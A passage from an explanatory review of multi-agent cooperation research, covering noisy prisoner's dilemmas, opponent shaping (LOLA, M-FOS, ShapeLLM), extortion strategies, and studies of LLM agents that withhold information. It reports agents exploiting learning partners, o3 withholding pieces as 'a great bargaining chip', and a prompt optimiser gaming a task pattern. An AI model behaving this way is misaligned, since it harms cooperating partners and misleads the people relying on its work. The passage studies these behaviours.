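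The decline begins when one agent mistakes an accidental defection for a deliberate one. That agent then chooses to defect, and its partner correctly infers that this was deliberate and retaliates. Both agents lower their estimates of p after these defections, so the next accident is more likely to set off retaliation. Tit-for-tat interrupts this process because it has no estimate to lower. It returns to cooperation as soon as its partner does.

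Single defections were much harder to judge than one might expect from the 97.3% figure. With the learned values of p, the one-step formula gives only a 52% chance that a defection after mutual cooperation was an accident when noise is 5% or 10%, and a 36% chance when noise is 15%. The agents were close to retaliating even when cooperation was still common.

The close match between p⁵ and actual cooperation is also weaker evidence than it looks. Mahadew and Shock acknowledge that three noise levels cannot establish the relationship. The agents also learned p from the same games, so the collapse in cooperation may have partly caused the fall in p that is supposed to explain it.

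Cooperation can survive 15% noise. When the agents started out believing that partners tend to return cooperation, they achieved mutual cooperation in 71% of rounds. Two players who always chose to cooperate would reach only 72%, because of slips. Agents that started out believing that partners tend to defect achieved mutual cooperation in only 14% of rounds.

Updating less often also helped. In the trial runs with 10% noise, agents that updated their model of the partner every 5 rounds achieved mutual cooperation in 17% of rounds, while those that updated it every 50 rounds achieved 74%. Frequent updates allowed a short run of accidents to change an agent's behaviour before later moves could correct its model of the partner.

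The researchers gave the true noise level to the inferring agent but not to the action-only agent, so some of the inferring agent's advantage may come from this information. Real agents would usually have to estimate how often a partner's actions fail, and the one-step rule shows how much depends on that estimate. The game also had only two players and two moves. The agents assumed that a partner's way of responding stayed fixed, which is false when the partner is also learning.

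The benefit of inferring a partner's choices also depends on the payoffs. Mahadew and Shock repeated the experiment with a stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation gives each player a higher payoff than defecting against a cooperator does. The two kinds of agents performed about equally well, and neither collapsed suddenly. Mistaking an accident for hostility does less harm when a partner has nothing to gain by exploiting the other player.

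### Longer memories in language-model agents

If quick reactions to a few defections can destroy cooperation, a longer record of past rounds might help. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Memory Curse* with seven open-weight language models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Copies of the same model played together for up to 500 rounds, and the researchers varied how many past rounds the copies could see, from none to 80. They told each model to maximise its long-run score and said there was a 99% chance of another round.

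In the prisoner's dilemma, Gemma 3 12B cooperated 2.7% of the time with no history and always cooperated when it could see one round. But longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Only two of these were in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation fell from 92.1% to 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 96.9% to 85.3% for Mistral 7B as the visible history grew from 2 rounds to 80. GPT-OSS-20B's decline did not require a very long history, since its cooperation had already fallen to 36.2% with five rounds. The other five models almost always cooperated when they could see at least one round.

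These results do not show that the models mistook accidents for hostility, because every defection was a move a model had chosen. Liu and colleagues write about "noisy" actions, but the experiment they describe did not replace any chosen moves with different ones.

Liu and colleagues argue that long histories make models think less about future cooperation without making them more suspicious. They counted words in the models' written reasoning. For GPT-OSS-20B, words such as "trust" and "mutual" became 57% less frequent as the history grew from 2 rounds to 80, and words such as "betray" and "risk" also declined slightly. Word counts cannot establish the cause, since cooperation may have broken down first and led the model to write less about it.

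To test the explanation, the researchers trained Mistral 7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from one of the other games. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 85.3% to 100%, and it also cooperated more in the other games. However, 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate in general as well as to think further ahead.

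There is stronger evidence that the content of the history matters more than its length. Liu and colleagues used a trust game, in which each player can again gain by defecting against a cooperator. They kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models.

Removing the written reasoning often reduced the decline in cooperation as well. With 80 rounds of history in the trust game, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 6.9% of the time when it reasoned in writing and 100% when it gave only its move. But GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma still fell from 96.8% to 25.3% when it gave no written reasoning, so written reasoning cannot be the whole cause.

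A short memory can work like the slow updating in Mahadew and Shock's agents, because both limit how much a few defections can change later play. But it does not protect an agent whose partner has a long memory. When Liu and colleagues paired two copies of Llama 4 Scout in the trust game, the copy that could see 2 rounds cooperated 32% of the time, and the copy that could see 80 rounds cooperated 4% of the time.

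## Partners that learn, and agents that shape their learning

Mahadew and Shock's agents treated a partner's way of responding as constant, but a partner that is still learning has no fixed policy to infer. Its goal may remain a high score while its policy changes after every game, so what an agent inferred from last week's games may no longer describe how the partner plays.

The agent's own actions contribute to these changes. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that a learner updates on what it has observed, which includes the other agent's actions. An agent that always sends files, whatever it receives in return, teaches its partner that it can get files without sending any. Opponent shaping deliberately uses this influence. The "opponent" can be any other agent, including one with mostly the same interests.

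### Why naive learners end up defecting

A naive learner improves its policy while treating its partner's as fixed. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a simple policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. After each game, the learner adjusts these probabilities in the direction that would have raised its score against the partner's current policy.

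That direction is usually towards defection. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability a after the learner cooperates, and with probability b after the learner defects. With the standard payoffs, a learner that always cooperates averages 3a points a round. One that always defects averages 5b + (1 − b), or 1 + 4b. Cooperation therefore pays better only if

3a − 4b − 1 > 0

A partner that chooses at random has a = b = 0.5, which makes the left-hand side −1.5, so the learner does better by defecting. The partner learns the same way and also starts to defect more. As a and b both fall towards zero, the left-hand side approaches −1, so defecting remains better for both learners.

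Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained 50 pairs of naive learners on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner gets −3. The learners averaged −1.98, close to the −2 they would have got by defecting in every round. Each was only trying to raise its own score, but someone who saw only their final games might conclude that they wanted to hurt each other.

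### Learning with opponent-learning awareness

Foerster and colleagues proposed a method called LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), in which an agent considers how its policy will affect its partner's next update. Write θ¹ and θ² for the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V¹ and V² for the total reward each agent can expect. A naive learner changes its policy by

δ ∇₁V¹(θ¹, θ²)

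where ∇₁V¹ is the direction in which changing θ¹ raises V¹ fastest and δ is the size of the step. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take a naive step of its own, Δθ² = η ∇₂V², and tries to maximise its reward after that step. If the step is small,

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹(θ¹, θ²)

The partner's step depends on θ¹, because the partner's best direction depends on how the first agent behaves. The LOLA agent can therefore differentiate its own reward through the partner's learning step. Substituting the naive step for Δθ², and treating ∇₂V¹ as constant while differentiating, gives the LOLA update:

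δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

The first term is the naive learner's update. In the second, ∇₂V¹ measures how much the agent would gain or lose if its partner's policy changed, and ∇₁∇₂V² measures how the agent's policy alters the direction in which the partner learns. The number η is the size of the step the agent expects its partner to take. If the partner does not learn, η should be zero, and the LOLA agent becomes a naive learner.

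The simplified game above shows why the second term can favour cooperation. If the LOLA agent cooperates with probability a after its partner cooperates and b after its partner defects, the partner gains 3a − 4b − 1 points a round by always cooperating instead of always defecting. The agent can increase this gain by raising a or lowering b, which makes its policy more like tit-for-tat. For tit-for-tat, with a = 1 and b = 0, the gain is 2 points a round.

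Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and their policies were consistent with tit-for-tat 81% of the time. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that this rediscovery of tit-for-tat surprised the researchers. In another experiment, two naive learners scored −1.99 each and two LOLA agents scored −1.04 each. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent scored −1.28 and the naive learner scored −1.54. An agent therefore did better by using LOLA, whichever of the two methods its partner used.

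Standard LOLA needs the exact numbers that define the partner's policy, which an opaque partner does not reveal. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the policy from the partner's actions. They used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin was the partner's colour. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour when they knew each other's policies, and about 60% when they estimated them. The version that estimated policies still used the partner's rewards and assumed that the partner learned naively.

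### When each agent assumes the other is naive

When two LOLA agents meet, each is wrong about how the other learns. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return.

The mistake leads to heavy losses in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive straight. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) gave a driver 1 point for going straight while the other swerved, and −1 for swerving while the other went straight. If both went straight, each lost 100 points. Against a naive learner, LOLA drove straight, the other learned to swerve, and LOLA averaged 0.94. When two LOLA agents played each other, each drove straight to make the other swerve, and they averaged −85.96. Each had reason to consider the other reckless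 or hostile, although both had only misjudged how the other would learn.

An agent could instead assume that its partner uses LOLA, but then a partner that reasons the same way would need a still higher order of LOLA, and so on. Willi and colleagues show that the updates may never converge as the order rises, even in simple games. Their method, COLA, trains two update rules together until each correctly anticipates the other. COLA converged under a wider range of assumed learning rates than LOLA did. In the prisoner's dilemma, it came close to the highest possible joint score, though it did not find tit-for-tat.

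LOLA can move agents away from a stable outcome they have already reached. Letcher and others suggested that this might happen because LOLA is inconsistent, meaning that its agents make incorrect assumptions about each other. Willi and colleagues later proved that agents with consistent update rules can have the same problem.

### Treating the partner's learning as the environment

Lu and colleagues avoid assumptions about how the partner learns. Their method, M-FOS (model-free opponent shaping), treats each complete game as one step in a larger game. At each step the agent chooses a policy for the next game, and its partner updates its own policy in whatever way it normally does. The agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total score over all the games:

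Σₜ V¹(θ¹ₜ, θ²ₜ)

Here t counts the games, and the simpler experiments had 100 of them. M-FOS treats the partner's whole learning process as part of the environment. LOLA looks only one learning step ahead, but an M-FOS agent can accept a lower score now if this leads its partner to a more useful policy many games later.

In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. The naive learner would have done better by defecting every round, which guarantees at least −2. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until its partner had become cooperative enough. It then alternated between a policy that gave the partner some reason to keep cooperating and one that simply defected. A naive learner changes its policy only gradually, so M-FOS could exploit its cooperation before the learner adjusted.

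Two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01 and mostly played tit-for-tat. They had started training with naive partners, which the researchers gradually replaced with other M-FOS agents. Agents trained with the same method and the same goal of a high score therefore exploited one kind of partner and cooperated with another.

M-FOS could see its partner's latest policy in these small games, but in the Coin Game it saw only the moves and their results. It still scored 44.26 against a standard learner, which scored −24.62. When two M-FOS agents played each other, each scored 20.56.

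In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network, DUOS, to work out how an agent should update its policy after each game. DUOS uses the agent's own payoffs and record of the game, including the partner's moves, but not the partner's policy, rewards or learning rule. They trained it to maximise the agent's score over 100 games without specifying any form of shaping, but its behaviour was consistent with shaping. DUOS had the highest average score in a tournament that included methods with access to the partner's policy or parameters.

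DUOS's cooperation with copies of itself is weaker evidence that self-interest leads to cooperation, because in those games each agent's reward was the average of their two scores. But its results against other learners suggest that hiding an agent's reasoning does not protect it from shaping, since another agent can influence it using only observations of how its behaviour changes.

### Extortion

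Extortion is a strategy that makes a partner's best response one that gives the extorter the larger share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player can enforce such a division without the other's agreement. If X is the extorter and Y its partner, their long-run average scores under the standard payoffs satisfy

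X's score − 1 = χ × (Y's score − 1)

The 1 is the score for mutual defection, and χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. With χ = 3, X, the extorter, gains three times as much as its partner from any cooperation. X can enforce this with a strategy that depends only on the previous round. The table compares one such strategy with tit-for-tat.

| Previous round | Extorter (χ = 3) cooperates | Tit-for-tat cooperates |
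|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 85% | 100% |
| Only X cooperated | 50% | 0% |
| Only the partner cooperated | 27% | 100% |
| Both defected | 0% | 0% |

If the partner always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in about 64% of rounds and averages 3.73 points a round, while the partner averages 1.91. If the partner always defects, both end up with 1 point a round. No other policy gives the partner more than 1.91, so a partner that cares only about its own score will learn to cooperate fully, even though it gets much less than the 3 points a round it would get from mutual cooperation.

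An extorter's demands are limited by its partner's incentive to cooperate. At χ = 5, the extorter's best score is 3.94 and the partner's is 1.59. As χ grows further, the partner's best score approaches 1, which leaves it no reason to cooperate. At χ = 1, the two players share the gains equally, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that enforce this.

Lu and colleagues paired M-FOS with a partner that had access to its next policy and could calculate the best response. Without any instruction to look for extortion, M-FOS settled on a strategy close to it and averaged −0.71, better than the −1 of mutual cooperation.

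Press and Dyson distinguish a partner that only adjusts its moves to raise its score from one that realises the extorter might change strategy. The second kind can refuse to cooperate until the extorter offers a fairer division. In the example with χ = 3, refusal lowers the partner's score by 0.91 points a round and the extorter's by 2.73. If the extorter then switches to fair play, the partner gains 1.09 points a round compared with giving in, so it makes up the loss from a ten-round refusal in nine rounds. But if the extorter's strategy is fixed, refusal achieves nothing. The partner therefore has to judge both what the extorter is doing now and whether it can change.

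People give in to extorters they believe are fixed. In laboratory experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs that followed either extortionate or generous strategies. Once they had learned the game, they cooperated at similar rates with both. Extortion scored higher than generosity when the game was long enough and the players knew they were facing a computer, and more than half of the extorters averaged above the mutual-cooperation score. People who knew the opponent was a program may have concluded that refusing would not change its behaviour. *Outlearning extortioners* argues for "unbending" strategies, which can foster fairness and cooperation where giving in would reward the extorter.

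Two fixed extorters do badly together. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak, commenting in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), consider two players who each guarantee themselves twice as much as the other. Both conditions can hold only if neither player gains anything, which means that both get 1 point a round in the formula above.

### How mutual extortion can lead to cooperation

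Two extorters that can still learn may escape this outcome, because each gives the other a reason to cooperate more and each learns from the incentives the other creates. Meulemans and colleagues used this idea to explain why LOLA agents cooperate. An agent learns to extort by playing with naive learners, and when two such agents meet, their attempts to extort each other push both towards cooperation. Training therefore has to include both naive learners and other agents that have learned to extort.

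Their method still divided agents into naive learners, which updated often, and shapers, which updated slowly and watched the others learn. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that a single agent can have both roles. Their agents were small neural networks that took account of everything that had happened so far in an episode. Such a network can adapt to a new partner during an episode without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Training also changes the weights between episodes.

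Each episode was a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. An agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy whose five probabilities of cooperating the researchers chose at random. Nothing identified the partner, so the agent had to infer the partner's likely responses from its moves.

Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. With A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, each agent learned to raise its own score. With predictive policy improvement (PPI), a network learned to predict the moves and rewards in a game, then used its predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds and favour the action with the higher simulated reward. Agents trained with either method learned to cooperate with one another.

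The researchers then removed parts of the set-up to see which ones mattered:

- In one test, they told each agent whom it was facing. It received the five probabilities of a fixed strategy or a signal that its partner was a learner.
- In the other, they removed the fixed strategies, so the agents trained only with other learners.

In both tests, the agents ended up defecting against each other. Weis and colleagues conclude that the agents cooperate only if they have to work out what kind of partner they face. An agent that knows from the start that its partner is a learner has less need to adapt during the episode, and its partner has less chance to influence it. Knowing a partner's identity can support cooperation in other ways, for example when agents have evidence that they will make similar decisions.

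Weis and colleagues also tested the steps of their explanation separately. They first trained a PPI agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to find the best response to each within an episode. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the first by exploiting how it adapted. When they paired two of these extorters and let both continue learning, each made the other more cooperative during episodes, and training reinforced the change until they cooperated.

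The first two steps also worked with A2C, but the third was less reliable. Pairs of A2C extorters at first moved towards cooperation, but some later collapsed into mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Mutual cooperation in this game was worth 1 point a round. The A2C extorter averaged about 1.25 against its frozen partner. The PPI extorter averaged about 0.9, which was more than its partner got but slightly less than it would have earned if both had always cooperated.

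The agents' cooperation was also selective. Partway through training, they began games with each other by attempting extortion, then became more cooperative. They mostly defected against partners they recognised as playing a fixed strategy unlike tit-for-tat. They had learned to tell whether a partner would reward cooperation, which does not require knowing what the partner wants.

Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models could develop cooperation in the same way, because they already learn in context and train on varied material. The experiments do not test this, since they used small networks in a game with two moves. A language model's training also may not include the same mixture of responsive and unresponsive partners.

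### Language models that shape other language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested shaping by having two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, play games of 20 rounds. One copy, the naive learner, saw the result of the previous round and updated its weights after every game. The other, the shaper, was trained with a method called ShapeLLM. It also saw a running count of how often each outcome had occurred, which carried over between games. It updated its weights only after five games, to maximise its total reward over all five, so it could learn how its behaviour in one game affected its partner in later ones.

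The table gives average points per round after training. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 4 points instead of 5. In the stag hunt, two players who hunt a stag together get 4 points each. A player who hunts a hare gets 3 if the other hunts a stag and 1 if both hunt hares.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
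| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with a larger reward to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper taught its partner to cooperate almost all the time while the shaper itself defected. The shaper cooperated at a high rate at first, cut that rate sharply, held it at a level that kept its partner cooperating, then slowly lowered it again. The result was more one-sided than extortion in Press and Dyson's sense, which leaves the partner better off cooperating. Here the partner could have raised its score from 0.10 to at least 1 by always defecting, but it may not have discovered this because it hardly ever defected by the end of training. Garcia Segura and colleagues measured the scores after training had ended, so the results do not show whether the partner would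 eventually have stopped cooperating.

Partners that started out more cooperative did slightly worse. Those that initially cooperated about 25%, 50% and 75% of the time ended with averages of 0.07, 0.04 and 0.01, respectively. The shaper reduced its own cooperation faster when its partner was cooperative from the start. It had to encourage a less cooperative partner for longer before it could exploit that partner.

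The shaper succeeded because its longer horizon let it observe and use changes in its partner between games. The running count alone did not explain this. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a similar count for the current game, both learners still ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

The same method also helped both players. In the stag hunt, 90% of naive pairs settled on hunting hares, but every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stags together. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 points and left its partner's rewards unchanged. The partner could still gain by defecting against a cooperator, yet it learned to cooperate and earned nearly three times as much as it would have from mutual defection.

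These experiments used one small model that could reply only with a single symbol per move, so the agents could not explain themselves, make promises or complain. The shaper also relied on its partner's weights being updated after every game. Shaping of this kind is a risk for agents whose developers train them on records of their interactions. Other agents may still be shaped within a single interaction, as Weis and colleagues' small networks were.

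### Recognising which kind of shaping is under way

An agent that responds to how its partner treats it gives the partner a reason to cooperate, but also a way to exploit it. LOLA's formula uses the same term for encouraging cooperation and for exploitation, because that term rewards any change in the partner's learning that raises the agent's own score. An agent could protect itself by never responding, but then it could not reward cooperation. The learners trained by Weis and colleagues mostly defected against partners that never responded.

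A partner's behavior may not reveal its intentions until it is too late. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat with a naive learner, then exploited it. It also played tit-for-tat with copies of itself, but kept cooperating with them. During the first stage, even an observer with a perfect record of its moves could not have predicted from them which outcome would follow.

An extorter that has already begun to take more than its share is easier to detect, although a few defections can look like accidents. For example, a partner that always cooperates might face either the extorter in the table or a tit-for-tat player whose moves go wrong 15% of the time. After a round of mutual cooperation, either opponent defects about 15% of the time. In the round after such a defection, the extorter defects again 73% of the time, about five times as often as the tit-for-tat player, which again defects only 15%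 of the time.

This comparison works because the extorter's probabilities are known. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that the definition of extortion requires a precise algebraic relationship between a player's probabilities of cooperating. An observer can only estimate these probabilities from a limited number of rounds, and a player can take an unfair share without exactly meeting the definition. A shaper that changes its policy from game to game, as M-FOS does, is even harder to identify.

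A more direct approach, based on the test of intention proposed by Ward and colleagues, is to guarantee what the shaper may be trying to obtain. If the partner promises to cooperate whatever happens, the shaper in the ordinary language-model experiment gets 3 points by cooperating and 4 by defecting, so it has no further reason to cooperate. The shaper with the modified reward gets 6 points by cooperating and 4 by defecting, so it should keep cooperating. The test can hurt the partner, which gets no points in each round that an exploitative shaper defects. It also works only if the shaper believes the guarantee. A shaper that still expects retaliation may keep cooperating for the same reason as before, and the partner will have learned nothing about the shaper's aim.

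## Telling inability from unwillingness in language-model agents

An agent can find out what its partner wants by promising to cooperate unconditionally, but it gives up a lot to do so. Researchers give up less when they run this kind of test because they control the agents' whole environment. They can take over one part of an agent's job and see whether the rest of the work improves.

Yadav and colleagues did this with language models that often left requests unanswered. Watching the models for longer would not have shown whether they were unable or unwilling to reply.

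### A group in which sharing is free

In their experiment, ten copies of a model work in a simulated company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as department budgets and quarterly sales figures, and each agent starts with different ones. Every agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces. An agent can ask others for the pieces it lacks, send pieces it holds, and submit a task once it has all four. A public directory shows who holds what, and messages are free and unlimited.

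The best policy is a simple one in which each agent asks for everything it lacks, sends everything others ask for, and submits its tasks as soon as it can. Agents can exchange pieces in one round and submit in the next, so each can finish two tasks every two rounds, and the group can finish about 200 in all. A program that followed this policy averaged 204 tasks, which Yadav and colleagues use as the ceiling.

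The study covered eight models, all from 2025, with five runs each. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the most tasks, 78.9% of those possible, and GPT-4.1-mini completed the fewest, 5.8%. OpenAI's o3 completed only 16.9%, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50.4%. The scores had almost no correlation (0.16) with general ability, as measured by votes on Chatbot Arena, but with only eight models, a real relationship could easily go undetected.

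### Automating half of the exchange

To find out why the groups fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system asked for every missing piece for the agents, and the agents decided whether to reply. The researchers reasoned that any remaining shortfall would come from unwillingness to share. In the other condition, the system truthfully answered every request, so the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. A shortfall here would come from a lack of competence.

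The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the ceiling.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |

The o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash groups both did badly when nothing was automated, but apparently for opposite reasons. The o3 agents did nearly everything right once replies were guaranteed. Guaranteed replies did not help the Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, which shared well when the system asked for the pieces but were bad at asking and submitting. Someone who saw only the two groups' totals might try to fix both the same way.

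### Three remedies

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes to the original set-up:

- An explicit protocol told the agents to request everything they needed, send information when asked, and submit tasks immediately.
- A bonus paid an agent $1,000 for each piece it truthfully shared, a tenth of the $10,000 it earned for a task.
- Limited visibility hid the other agents' earnings and the public system messages. It also removed each agent's record of its own earlier private notes.

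The next table gives the average number of tasks completed.

| Model | Original | Protocol | Bonus | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |

The bonus, which gave even a selfish agent a reason to share, helped o3 most, nearly tripling its output. Models with competence problems, such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1-mini, gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. Limiting visibility doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%, a drop within the variation between runs. Yadav and colleagues suggest that seeing others' earnings made some models competitive but helped others coordinate. The researchers hid several things at once, so it is unclear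 from the results which of them mattered.

The remedies match the diagnoses only roughly. GPT-5-mini did well when the system replied for it, which suggests it was competent but unwilling, yet the protocol helped it more than the bonus did. One reason may be that the protocol includes instructions to share as well as instructions for asking and submitting, so it addresses both kinds of failure. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the clearest case of incompetence in the table, gained only 21% from the protocol, and its scores varied so much between runs that this gain is uncertain.

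### Whether withholding shows intention

Automating requests only partly isolates willingness, because a willing agent still has to notice each request, name the right recipient, copy the names and values of the pieces exactly, and submit its own tasks. Automating replies removes both the choice to reply and the work of replying, so it cannot show whether an agent was able to do that work.

Automating requests seems to have done more than correct o3-mini's mistakes in asking. Correcting those mistakes could not have lowered the group's output, yet it fell from 50.4% of the ceiling to 17.2%. The agents also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they held all the pieces, down from 95%. Selfishness does not explain this, because an agent that fails to submit a finished task lowers its own score. The automatic requests went to every listed holder in every round, and the agents may have had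 too many to handle. GPT-5-mini's output also fell, by half, when requests were automated, even though it answered 65% of them, up from 45%.

The share of requests answered is a poor measure of withholding, because an agent that asks three colleagues for the same piece needs only one reply. With the explicit protocol, DeepSeek-R1 reached 82% of the ceiling while answering 57% of requests.

Agents can also fail to share information without deciding to withhold it. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) divides communication failures into messages that lose essential information, relevant evidence that agents never send, and evidence that the recipient misuses. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for agents in simulated homes, includes a task in which one agent knows which cabinet a picture frame belongs in but cannot enter the room. It should immediately tell a partner who can. *EnactToM* classes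 failing to pass on such information as a failure of theory of mind, meaning the agent did not work out what its partner knew or needed. This would look the same to the partner as deliberate withholding.

The case for unwillingness is strongest for o3. The protocol gave it exact instructions and raised its output to 63 tasks, while the bonus raised it to 100. A bonus provides a motive but no new ability. It may also have drawn the model's attention to sharing, but the protocol did that too. However, some of the improvement came from o3 submitting more of its ready tasks. That share rose from 45% to 77%, while the share of requests it answered rose only from 60% to 69%.

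Even deliberate withholding does not show that an agent wants the group to fail. In its private notes, o3 described one piece as "a great bargaining chip". It may have been keeping pieces to trade for others it needed, perhaps in the mistaken belief that this was the best way to complete tasks. Researchers could apply the causal test of intention by guaranteeing an agent all the pieces it needs while still letting it decide whether to answer other agents' requests. An agent that was holding out for a trade would then have no reason to withhold, but one that wanted to keep the others' earnings down still would. Automating replies could not distinguish these motives because it guaranteed agents the pieces but no longer let them decide whether to share.

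### How much the private notes can show

Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 private notes for phrases such as "withhold", "maintain leverage" and "prioritize my own". They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's notes, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. They conclude that the cooperation failures were deliberate.

The notes support what the bonus suggests for o3, but not for o3-mini. Only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes contained such phrases, even though Yadav and colleagues class both models as limited by their cooperation. The o3-mini runs used in this analysis averaged 27 tasks, compared with 103 in the original condition, so the notes cannot all come from the runs they are meant to explain.

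The study's instructions require each reply to list the agent's actions first and then notes "explaining your complete strategy for this turn". A language model writes its reply in order, so the notes may explain choices it has already made, although the study describes them as reasoning that comes before the agent chooses its actions. The notes can still affect later rounds, because the agent normally sees its earlier notes.

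Agents may also have copied the language of trade from one another. In a sample of what an agent sees midway through a run, several colleagues are already offering to exchange pieces. If one agent starts bargaining and the other nine follow, a word count will treat their notes as ten separate signs of the same motive. A phrase search would also count a note that rejects bargaining. Written reasoning has wider problems as evidence, but these features of the experiment alone make the notes much weaker support than the bonus.

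### Later models and costly help

Experiments with newer models have mostly studied situations in which an agent must give something up to help another. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) gave each agent a choice with one hidden unsafe option. Only another agent could discover which option was unsafe, and to do so it had to pay a fee and give up a chance to earn a reward for its own work. It could then post a warning.

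In a simplified version with a scripted partner, the helper's gain in points was

α − 0.35 − k

where α is its share of the team's reward, 0.35 is the reward it gives up, and k is the fee. A selfish agent should therefore help only when α is greater than 0.35 + k. The five models in this test identified the more profitable option at least 99.7% of the time, so any that chose the other one probably did so knowingly.

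GPT-5.6 Sol acted almost exactly as the formula predicts. It never helped when it would lose 0.05 points, helped 69% of the time when it would break even, and always helped when it would gain 0.05. Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping would lower its score, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%. In their explanations, the Claude models sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to protecting the other agent.

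Fable 5's willingness to help in the simplified game did not carry over to the full game, where its partner was another language model. There, it looked for the unsafe option in 56% of episodes when the fee was zero but in only 6% when the fee was 0.15, and its teams never succeeded at any fee. An observer who had seen only the simplified game would have expected a much more helpful partner.

Malenfant also shows that a good team score doesn't always come from helping. An automated method for improving prompts raised the success rate of Muse Spark 1.1 from 22% to 100%, while the share of decisions in which the model helped at its own expense fell from 51% to 0.3%. The improvement relied on a pattern in the task, where the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed that pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

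*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and found that the more capable ones lost less of their individual performance when they had to work together. The weakest lost about half. Performance on a joint task depends on competence as well as willingness, so this result may not contradict Yadav and colleagues, who found no correlation between capability and cooperation.

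Reasoning ability may make a model less generous when contributing is costly. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave agents 20 tokens a round and let them contribute to a common pool. Each token in the pool grew to 1.6, which all members shared equally, so contributing helped the group but cost the contributor. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. The instructions did not ask the models to maximise the group's income, so keeping tokens did not violate them. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) describes the evidence on reasoning models as mixed.

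Training agents to collaborate does not necessarily make them withhold less information. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), trained agents became less likely to ignore what their teammates told them, but a language-model judge found withholding in 18.7% of their conversations, compared with 18.5% before training. The three models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

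### Blaming the agent or the circumstances

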